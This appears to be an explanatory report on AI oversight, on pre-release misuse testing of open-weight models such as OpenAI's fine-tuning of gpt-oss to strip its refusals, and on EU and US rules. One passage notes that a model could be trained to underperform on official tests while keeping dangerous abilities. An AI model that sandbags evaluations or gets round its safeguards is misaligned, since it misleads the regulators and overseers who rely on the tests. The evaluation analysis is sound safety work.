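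A more recent trial found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before they had the tool, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The tool helped the seven less experienced doctors while they had it, raising their rate from 31.9% to 39.5%. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, it was no better or worse than before they had the tool.

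The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Polish estimate ranges from an 11% to a 47% fall in the odds of a find, while the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors ranges from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A modest decline would fit both, although the studies counted slightly different things. The doctors' access to the tool also differed. The Polish doctors still had it on other days and may have come to rely on it, while the Norwegian doctors knew it was gone.

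*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. It is reasonable to worry that doctors who use AI lose skill, but researchers have not established that they do. Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly to people who give up a task than to those who keep doing it with help, and the doctors in the Polish study all kept performing colonoscopies. A programmer who no longer writes code is closer to the case she had in mind.

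### What makes review work

Review works best when the reviewer knows the task well and forms an opinion before seeing the machine's. In a study that Romeo and Conti cover, 210 nurses and doctors assessed wounds, and those with better diagnostic skill and specific training in wound care were less likely to accept wrong advice. In another experiment, researchers made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it or ask for it. These measures, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced reliance on wrong answers more than explanations did. Participants liked them less because they took more effort, so a company that chooses its review software by user satisfaction may choose a less effective one. Some people who decide first also stick to their own answer when the AI is right.

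Reviewers also need time, because people under time pressure stay closer to the AI's suggestion. A study of hiring decisions found that telling people the AI might be wrong made them check more, but stressing that they were responsible for the decision did not. Organisations often give an employee formal responsibility for an AI system's output but little information about where it fails. Gaube and colleagues warn that this creates an illusion of control, because the overseer takes the blame for harm they lack the means to prevent.

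Even expert reviewers can lack authority. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

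The system has to make review possible. The EDPS notes that automated systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle, so designers can't assume that the systems will hand those cases to a person. In 2016 a Tesla driving on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. A driver can't take over in time if the car gives no warning. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, the AI automatically passed the riskiest scans to a second reader.

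When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or changes that people can undo. These features make the reviewer's job easier. If a company can reverse any payment within a day, a clerk who misses an error at first has another chance to catch it.

Reviewers also have to find out when they were wrong. The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that screening had missed because patients eventually fell ill. For errors that stay hidden, an organisation can slip known mistakes into the review queue, as Anthropic did with its testers. This gives reviewers practice at spotting errors they would otherwise seldom see, and lets the organisation measure how much they catch instead of assuming it.

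## What can tests before release show about misuse, and what can they miss?

Tests before release can show that a model has a dangerous ability. They are much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may not have got the model to perform at its best, and other people may improve it later. This matters most for open-weight models, which developers can't take back once released. To account for these limits, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it before the company released the ordinary version.

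### From a test score to a claim about harm

Suppose a model attacks a simulated company network and fails every time, and its developer concludes that publishing the weights won't help criminals break into real companies. That conclusion depends on three assumptions:

1. The testers brought out the model's full ability.
2. The task stands in for a step that a real attack would need.
3. The real world resembles the test in the ways that matter.

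A capable model can look harmless if testers don't draw out what it can do. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%.

Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too little computing power. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, reports AISI's finding that models succeed at hacking tasks more often when they can use more tokens. Earlier tests with small token budgets therefore probably underestimated what attackers could do. Comparisons between models may be less affected. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task in its July study, each open-weight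 model still matched the same closed models.

The tasks may also be a poor measure of how much a model would help an attacker. In biology, OpenAI's High threshold is about whether a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats, but its tests compare the model with scientists who have doctorates. A model can do worse than these scientists and still help a beginner a lot. In the computer-based biology trial, experts scored 22% on practical virology and beginners without AI scored 5%, so a model that scored 15% would do worse than the experts but three times as well as the beginners. Tests can also overstate how much a model helps. Models that beat specialists on written tests did not clearly help beginners finish the work in a laboratory.

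Some testing errors make models look more dangerous than they are. A model with web access can look up the answers to a published test, so OpenAI blocked sites that contained them. An early version of one of OpenAI's biology tests overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to how an altered version would behave. Wallace and colleagues instead imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a similar model from scratch. They removed the refusals of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models, and then trained one version for biology and another for hacking, neither of which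 they published.

They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The table combines their findings with those in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety report on the release.

| Test | Experts' score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below |
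| Obscure laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below | 1 point above |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured | | 3 points below |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Not measured | | Both 0% |

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in hacking or biology. The evidence is stronger for hacking than for biology. SecureBio ran four further biology tests and found that the altered model did about as well as o3 on average, so it is safer to say that the model was no better than o3 than to say it was worse.

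The comparison with experts also depends on how OpenAI defined an expert score. On obscure laboratory knowledge, the 80% score comes from taking a group of experts' most common answer to each question. An individual expert who did better than four-fifths of the others scored 63%, and every model beat that. For the unpublished procedures, OpenAI based the pass mark on only 12 scientists, so a few people's scores strongly affect it.

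Training for hacking made little difference on professional challenges, where the altered model beat the original by less than the margin of error. The original had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access seldom helped. Most failures had little to do with security and happened because the model misjudged how long a command would take, struggled with its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon.

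An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues modelled the share of challenges that the model would solve within k attempts as

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means that a model that has failed once is likely to fail again in the same way. With p = 5%, for example, independent attempts would reach 75% after about 27 tries, but with α = 0.5 it would take about 730. Fitting the formula to their results, they estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That may be practical for someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program at home. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

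The paper gives several reasons why it may have underestimated the danger. The training data was small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were simple, and other researchers have got better results from systems that divide a long attack among several agents. Further training on biology texts might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Many of the tests use harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and some scores have error margins several points wide. The scores don't measure some things that matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to run and how often it makes things up.

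OpenAI asked outsiders to check the method. METR (2025) did so under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and did not consider whether the company should release the model. It paid particular attention to the test on published procedures, which has 108 questions about mistakes in laboratory instructions, because o3 had already passed the expert level on OpenAI's three other biology tests. A judgement about biological weapons could therefore depend heavily on this one test. METR also recommended dropping the test because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, saying that nothing else measured the same skill.

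### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

The study supports a conclusion about gpt-oss in August 2025, but the same comparison would no longer show that the best open-weight models are below High in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was well below that level. Seven months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High, and the downloadable GLM-5.3 has since scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The index is not OpenAI's test, so this doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 is at High. But a developer could no longer argue that GLM-5.3 must be below High because it is less capable than a model that is below High.

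The evidence in biology is less direct. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system from July 2025, as having High capability in biology. If SaferAI was right that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models, GLM-5.2 has probably passed that level. In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in general capability by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI.

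Wallace and colleagues had warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and developers would then probably need new ways to release them safely.

### When small additions add up

OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download, by comparing it with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the four at biology, but this overstates its lead because OpenAI had not given the others the same extra training. On most of the biology tests, at least one rival scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk without substantially advancing what open models could do, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. In the version of their paper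 presented at a 2026 conference, they describe the net new harm as "limited".

The argument from marginal risk is reasonable for a single release. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm. But the same argument can justify a long series of releases that nobody would have accepted all at once.

Suppose an attack of some kind succeeds 2% of the time without AI, and developers agree to publish a model only if it raises the success rate by no more than a tenth over the best model already available. The first release raises the rate to 2.2%, which looks negligible. After n releases, the rate is

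2% × 1.1ⁿ.

The figure reaches 5.2% after ten releases and 13.5% after twenty, almost seven times where it started, even though every developer has followed the rule. An absolute limit of 5% would have stopped the tenth release. Its developer could correctly object that the ninth model is already public and that the tenth adds only half a percentage point. An absolute limit therefore achieves little unless it binds every developer.

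Imprecise tests make the problem worse. If a test can't distinguish models less than five points apart, five successive models can each be four points better than the last without a significant increase at any step, even though the total gain is 20 points.

The baseline can also change during testing. OpenAI initially compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study, too late for SecureBio's tests, and made gpt-oss look like less of an advance. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step.

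### What a run of failures can show

If a model has a chance p of success in each of n independent trials, the chance that it fails every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with no successes, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 100 attempts in a test all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

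In the test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 produced the most serious kind of exploit for none of the 41 Chrome flaws. The 95% upper bound on its true success rate is therefore about 7% (3/41 ≈ 0.07). The strongest closed models averaged 49%, so the result is good evidence that Kimi K3 was far behind them, but weaker evidence that it can't produce such exploits at all. At a 7% success rate, someone who tried it on ten similar flaws would have about an even chance of at least one success.

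The rule also holds only if the trials are a fair sample of what an attacker would face. All 41 flaws were in one program, so the 7% is weak evidence about other software. The figure also applies only to the tools and effort those testers used.

Repeating the same few tasks doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI ran 30 trials on each of five simulated networks. Thirty failures on one network give an upper bound of about 10% on the success rate for that network. The 150 runs together don't support a bound of 2% for networks in general, because they aren't independent: a model that fails to get into a network once will probably fail there again. If each network counts as a single trial, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45%.

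David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He is right if "safe" means that nobody could ever get the system to do harm. A large, well-chosen set of tests can still support a narrower claim that the system is safe for a specified use and against a specified attacker, though this is becoming harder. Zhang notes that in the same month, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

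### How a released model can improve

A test measures a model together with the training, tools and computing available at the time, all of which can improve after the model is released. For example, GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2 and differed from it only in post-training. GLM-5.2 had matched the hacking ability of the best closed models of February 2026, but GLM-5.3 came close to the best of April.

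Differences in training may explain why OpenAI, by contrast, found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. OpenAI trained the model on only 264 hacking challenges, while most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of tools. Z.ai was trying to build a better programming agent, and broader training of that kind may correct such weaknesses. OpenAI's result therefore covers only one fairly narrow kind of training, and other kinds might improve a model's hacking much more.

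Few criminals could do what Z.ai did, but they may be able to use a model that someone else has retrained. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains an open-weight model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights, which a criminal could download for free. OpenAI did not cover this case in its study because it assumed that the attacker would pay for the training.

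New software can have a similar effect without changing the weights. A program that keeps notes during a long attack, or passes each part to a separate agent, may get a model past a point where it used to stall. A developer can repeat its tests when such a tool appears, but can do little about a bad result once the weights are public.

### Simulated and defended networks

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and the model starts with access, so it doesn't have to steal a password or trick an employee. Defenders alone could make a large difference. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then stopped the attack. A model that always completed the undefended simulation would complete only about 19% of its attacks on the defended version (0.95³² ≈ 0.19).

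Other differences make the test harder than a real attack. In a real attack, a person can help the model when it gets stuck. A criminal can also leave a difficult target and try another, while a model in a test has to attack the network it is given. Suppose a model can break into one company network in a hundred. It would fail on all five networks in a small test about 95% of the time, but a criminal who used it against 2,000 companies would get into about 20.

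The attacks of autumn 2026 resembled this example. DeepSeek V4 Pro had done poorly on The Last Ones in July, yet ARTEX users, who favoured DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models, broke into many organisations. A poor result on one long attack is weak evidence that a model can't be used for large numbers of easy ones, and a good result doesn't show that a model could defeat a bank's security team.

Adding active defenders to the simulated networks would improve estimates of the threat to well-protected organisations. To estimate the threat to everyone else, testers would need many more networks, most of them simple and badly maintained.

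### Choosing the attacker before the test

The right number of attempts, the budget and the target all depend on who the attacker is. Zhang proposes that developers write a description of the likely attacker before designing their tests, covering six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Money, for instance, runs from less than $1,000 to more than $10 million.

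One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone, has little money and can use a university laboratory for several months. The student already knows the basic facts, so a quiz would show little about how much a model helps. It would be better to have trained biologists plan a project with and without the model. Another example is a gang of five people with rented computers, a moderate budget and about a week. They know little about their target, so the test should measure whether the model speeds up their research on it. A vague label such as "moderately capable" would fit both the student and the gang, even though they call for different tests.

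Company policies are rarely this specific. Zhang examined the policies of 12 developers in April 2026. Magic, a small AI company, described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. For biological and similar weapons, Amazon referred only to someone who is not an expert in the subject. Nvidia and Cohere did not describe an attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published nothing of this kind, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

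The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend between $1 million and $10 million. Zhang cites an analysis of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. OpenAI therefore assumed a larger budget than most known terrorists have had. But Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin, so OpenAI's assumption was not a true worst case.

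Zhang suggests that companies register these descriptions before they know the results, as medical researchers do with their plans for a trial, and that an independent body check whether the tests match them. This would stop a company from changing its imagined attacker after a bad result, but not from choosing a weak one at the start. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whether or not they fit the description, so developers of such models would need several descriptions, including one of the strongest plausible attacker. Zhang's levels are also untested, and those at the top of the money scale rest on very few cases.

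A description of the attacker also helps outsiders little if they don't know which result would have stopped the release. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore judge how thoroughly OpenAI tested gpt-oss, but not how close the model came to those thresholds.

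## What does the law ask of models below its thresholds?

Developers of models below the legal compute thresholds have light duties in the European Union and almost none in the United States. All the small models that Puri considered as tools for fraud, propaganda and fake images are below the EU's threshold. But some EU rules depend on what an AI system does, regardless of how much compute its training used. In December 2026 the EU banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and from December 2027 it will require human oversight of AI in areas such as hiring and policing.

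### Compute thresholds in Europe and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it is just as capable.

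That power matters because a strong model can fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 was close to the frontier when it came out in January 2025. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law concerns catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would therefore not cover most fraud and fake images, even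 if a frontier model produced them.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that also covered some smaller models distilled from frontier models, but amendments then brought the act closer to California's.

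The US government's reviews of frontier models are voluntary. According to The Next Web, the White House's framework provides for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk, but when it was new, it reportedly did not cover open-weight models.

| Rule | Line | Duties below the line | Someone who alters a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation. | Takes on a developer's duties if the change is significant |
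| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | None under this law | Covered only if they use that much computing themselves |
| US voluntary reviews | Certain closed frontier models | None | None |

Criminals who alter a model will rarely meet the EU's test for becoming its legal "provider". According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a person becomes the provider when they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest, as a rough guide, that this happens when the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a third is 9 × 10²³. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 examples of 1,000 tokens each, which may be enough to remove its refusals, takes about 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a hundred-millionth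 of that amount.

Other duties in the AI Act have no compute threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that, since August, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI. Deepfakes must be labelled, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect. These rules could expose some cloned voices and fake pictures, but criminals have no reason to comply. Tse and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an open-weight model locally can leave out the marks.

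Many of the best open-weight models come from China. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but the rules mostly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights. They would do little to stop the release of a model that is good at hacking.

### Human oversight of high-risk systems

The AI Act also regulates AI by its use. A system that ranks job applicants is normally "high-risk" even if the model inside it is tiny. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

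- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

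These are sensible requirements for preventing accidents, but they don't cover most of the misuse seen so far. A chatbot that writes scam emails is not a high-risk system under the Act, and the one that prepares a company's payments probably isn't either. Even in hiring, an employer who wants to discriminate could appoint a well-trained overseer who lets the biased results through. Discrimination law forbids this, but Article 14 adds little protection.

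The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The first were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the EU published their postponement nine days earlier, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, the start date now depends on the type of system:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives these as including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management.
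- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The EU delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay will still have effects after the new dates, because a system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without the oversight that Article 14 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

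### Can anyone enforce awareness of automation bias?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They doubt that regulators can easily enforce it.

Awareness is a state of mind, so it is hard to prove that somebody lacked it. One wrong approval proves little, because careful people make mistakes too. A regulator would usually need many decisions by the same overseer, or an experiment that recreated the working conditions, which would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only practical method for now. An expert could examine the instructions an overseer received, or check the times of the approvals for signs of inattention.

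It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's (0.3 ÷ 0.4), which breaks the promise, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the list may have deferred to the machine, or may have considered the result and judged it fair.

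The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias also falls on the provider, which controls the system's design and instructions. The deployer controls workload and training, which affect the bias too. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers must take measures that actually reduce the bias, even though a provider could decide that a printed warning is enough. They argue that deployers should share this duty, and they warn against overcorrection, because an overseer who rejects too many good results can harm the people the decisions affect.

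They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement by experiment would be better, but they expect little willingness to bear the cost. They chose standards because they thought an amendment to the Act was unlikely. The EU did amend the Act a year later, but left Article 14 unchanged.

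A provider can exempt a system on the high-risk list from Article 14 by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. No authority reviews this decision before the system goes on sale. Yet a person may change a correct assessment because the system's result differs, which is the problem Article 14 is meant to address.

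### Would a lower compute threshold help?

If small models can do harm, lawmakers could lower the compute thresholds to include them. Puri argues against simply lowering the thresholds, because ordinary businesses and researchers also need a lot of compute. The table gives Puri's estimates for five legitimate jobs.

| Job | Computing needed (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|
| Training a recommendation system | 1 million to 10 million |
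| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Checking a 1,000-person company's emails for phishing for 8 hours | 100 to 1,000 |
| Transcribing calls at a 20-seat call centre for 8 hours | 10 to 100 |

Puri concludes that each job takes more computing than any of the harmful campaigns in the study, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also disrupt legitimate work. This seems too strong for the last two jobs. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model with 7 billion parameters wrote the 65,000 Brexit posts at 75 tokens each, it would need

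65,000 × 75 × 2 × (7 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ operations,

or about 70,000 trillion. That is far more than the call centre or the email filter needs, about as much as the self-driving car and less than the other two. The conclusion survives in a weaker form, because no limit on computing would separate the harmful uses from the legitimate ones.

Puri's comparison is about running models, so it applies best to limits on who can get powerful chips. The EU and California count the computing used in training, where a lower threshold would cause a different problem. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 8 × 10²² operations. The EU would have to lower its threshold more than a hundredfold to include that model, which would impose the heaviest duties on many universities and small companies. It would also have to keep lowering the threshold as smaller models improved.

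A high compute threshold still has advantages. Most developers can see at once that they won't cross it. Puri accepts that limits on computing also hinder harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones.

### Thresholds based on tested ability

A threshold based on what a model can do would be more closely tied to the harm lawmakers want to prevent, and would not depend on how efficiently the developer trained the model. Regulators could test models for skills such as persuasion, deception and hacking, then restrict access to models that reach a dangerous level.

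Puri supports this approach but sees practical problems. Tests go out of date quickly, and regulators would need enough expertise and money to keep replacing them. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on the official tests while keeping its dangerous abilities. And regulators could not thoroughly test every model developers publish.

A workable compromise would be to use compute to choose which models to test first, and also test any smaller model that does unusually well on public tests. The Commission can already do something like this, because it has the power to designate models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But ability tests would do little about harms that don't require exceptional ability, such as fake nude images.

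### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

The EU has addressed those images by banning a particular harm instead. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban took effect on 2 December. It covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

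Nobody may put an AI system on the EU market if it is intended to make such material. The ban also applies to a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards against making such material, if people can predictably and repeatedly get it to do so without significant technical changes. Using any system for this purpose is also banned. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

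The ban's great advantage is that it has no size threshold, so it would cover an app as simple as DeepNude. It is also narrow enough to allow most legitimate uses. For example, it doesn't cover cartoons or pictures that a general-purpose tool produces by accident.

The ban's requirements for open-weight image models are less clear. If a few minutes of retraining can remove a model's safeguards, its legality may depend on whether the retraining counts as a "significant technical modification". The European Union says a developer's duty to correct misuse should take account of how the developer released the system, including open-source releases. The Commission's guidelines might settle more of this, but they are still in draft, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 8 January 2027.

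The ban on use may also miss many private offenders. It applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. Someone who makes a fake nude image of a former partner may therefore fall outside the ban, although criminal law may still apply.

Lawmakers can write a rule like this only for a harm they have already recognised, and this one came seven years after DeepNude. Such a rule also works only where the forbidden output is easy to describe. A similar ban on systems that can write dishonest business letters would cover almost every chatbot.

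### Duties on sites that host models

The EU's new ban covers releasing and using a system, but its wording does not mention sites that only host someone else's model. Tse and colleagues consider such sites the natural place for identity checks and monitoring once a developer has lost control of the weights. A duty on hosts could help even when the developer is anonymous or abroad.

But a hosting site can monitor how a model is used only if it also runs the model. Tse and colleagues also note that limits on a model's permitted uses often disappear when somebody uploads an altered version. Strict rules might drive uploaders to less careful sites, and identity checks on every download would burden many honest students and researchers. A narrower duty to remove models made for a banned purpose and block known copies would avoid most of that burden. It would not help much against general-purpose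 models, because they have no single harmful purpose that would justify removing them.

### Risk frameworks for open-weight developers

Tse and colleagues' main proposal is a voluntary framework for developers, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3. Before release, a developer places its model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish the weights of a green model. A yellow model needs extra safeguards and a restricted or staged release, and the developer holds back a red model.

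The choice of zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after a well-resourced group alters it, and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody can withdraw it. These factors are a better basis for the decision than compute, but they leave the developer a lot of room for judgement.

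For models well below the frontier, the framework recommends only simplified tests and self-governance by developers and the open-source community. This saves effort when a release adds little to what people can already download. But the frontier keeps moving, so a model well below it in two years could be more capable than those Tse and colleagues want developers to test thoroughly today. They recognise that small increases in risk can add up and ask developers to review the trend periodically.

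Z.ai has a commercial interest in light rules, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring a voluntary framework. Still, the framework is an improvement, since Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. It may also influence developers whom European and American rules hardly affect. Tse and colleagues leave open who should be held responsible when someone alters an open-weight model after release and uses it to do harm.

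## What evidence would show that human oversight keeps a system under control?

To show that people control an AI system, a company needs evidence about that system in actual use, with its actual overseers. The company also has to name the harm and state how often it still happens. The claim "a human is always in the loop" gives no rate of harm, so no count of mistakes could prove it wrong.

The company whose clerks approve payments could make a testable claim. In an example with invented figures, the company might say that with the current version of the software and trained clerks who each review at most 200 payments a day, fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes out with the wrong amount or to the wrong account. Its evidence could be that an audit found errors in one in 500 of the payments the software prepared, and that the clerks caught 297 of 300 errors the company planted. Together these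 figures imply about one bad payment in 50,000, which leaves some margin for luck in the test. An auditor who found ten bad payments among 20,000 would show the claim to be false.

For AI that acts alone, Aguirre similarly requires a justified estimate of how likely it is to fail. In *Keep the Future Human*, he hopes that developers can eventually justify such estimates with mathematical proofs, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. He notes that programmers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs. The payments company could perhaps prove that its software never releases money without a clerk's approval, but not that the clerk will notice a wrong amount.

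### Writing the claim down

Manheim and Homewood propose a form with seven entries for each method of supervision. The table fills it in for the clerks.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Method | A clerk approves each payment before the money leaves |
| Timing and type | While the system is running; human control |
| Risks it reduces | Wrong amounts and wrong accounts caused by misread invoices |
| Human involvement | One clerk compares the payment with the original invoice and can reject it |
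| Conditions for it to work | At most 200 payments a day; the software has no other way to send money |
| Ways it can fail | Tiredness; habit; a forged invoice that matches the payment |
| Review plan | Planted errors every month, and a new trial whenever the software changes |

Fraud by the clerk is missing from the risks, so nobody can cite this form as evidence that the company is protected against it.

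Manheim and Homewood want developers to choose measures of success and review dates while they are still planning the system. They also want companies to reconsider the supervision whenever the use changes. For example, a self-driving car may depend on an adult in the driving seat to take over in heavy rain, which fails if the owner starts using the car to send children to school alone. They argue that the company should publish its documentation or have outsiders review it, because otherwise nobody can distinguish its claims from "safety-washing", a show of safety that gives false assurance.

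### Arguing that a system can't do harm, or that something would stop it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a broad conclusion into smaller claims that people can check one at a time. The supervision form could be part of a safety case.

Some of these claims are about what a model cannot do. A developer might argue that a model is too weak to write a working program that exploits a software flaw, even when a skilled user tries hard to get one from it. To support that claim, testers should switch off the safeguards, get the best performance they can from the model and show that it still fails.

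A developer may instead accept that the model could write the program but argue that a safeguard, such as a filter, a reviewer or an account ban, would prevent the harm. Testing this claim requires a model or a person able to do the harm, because testing a filter only against a weak model provides very little evidence that it works.

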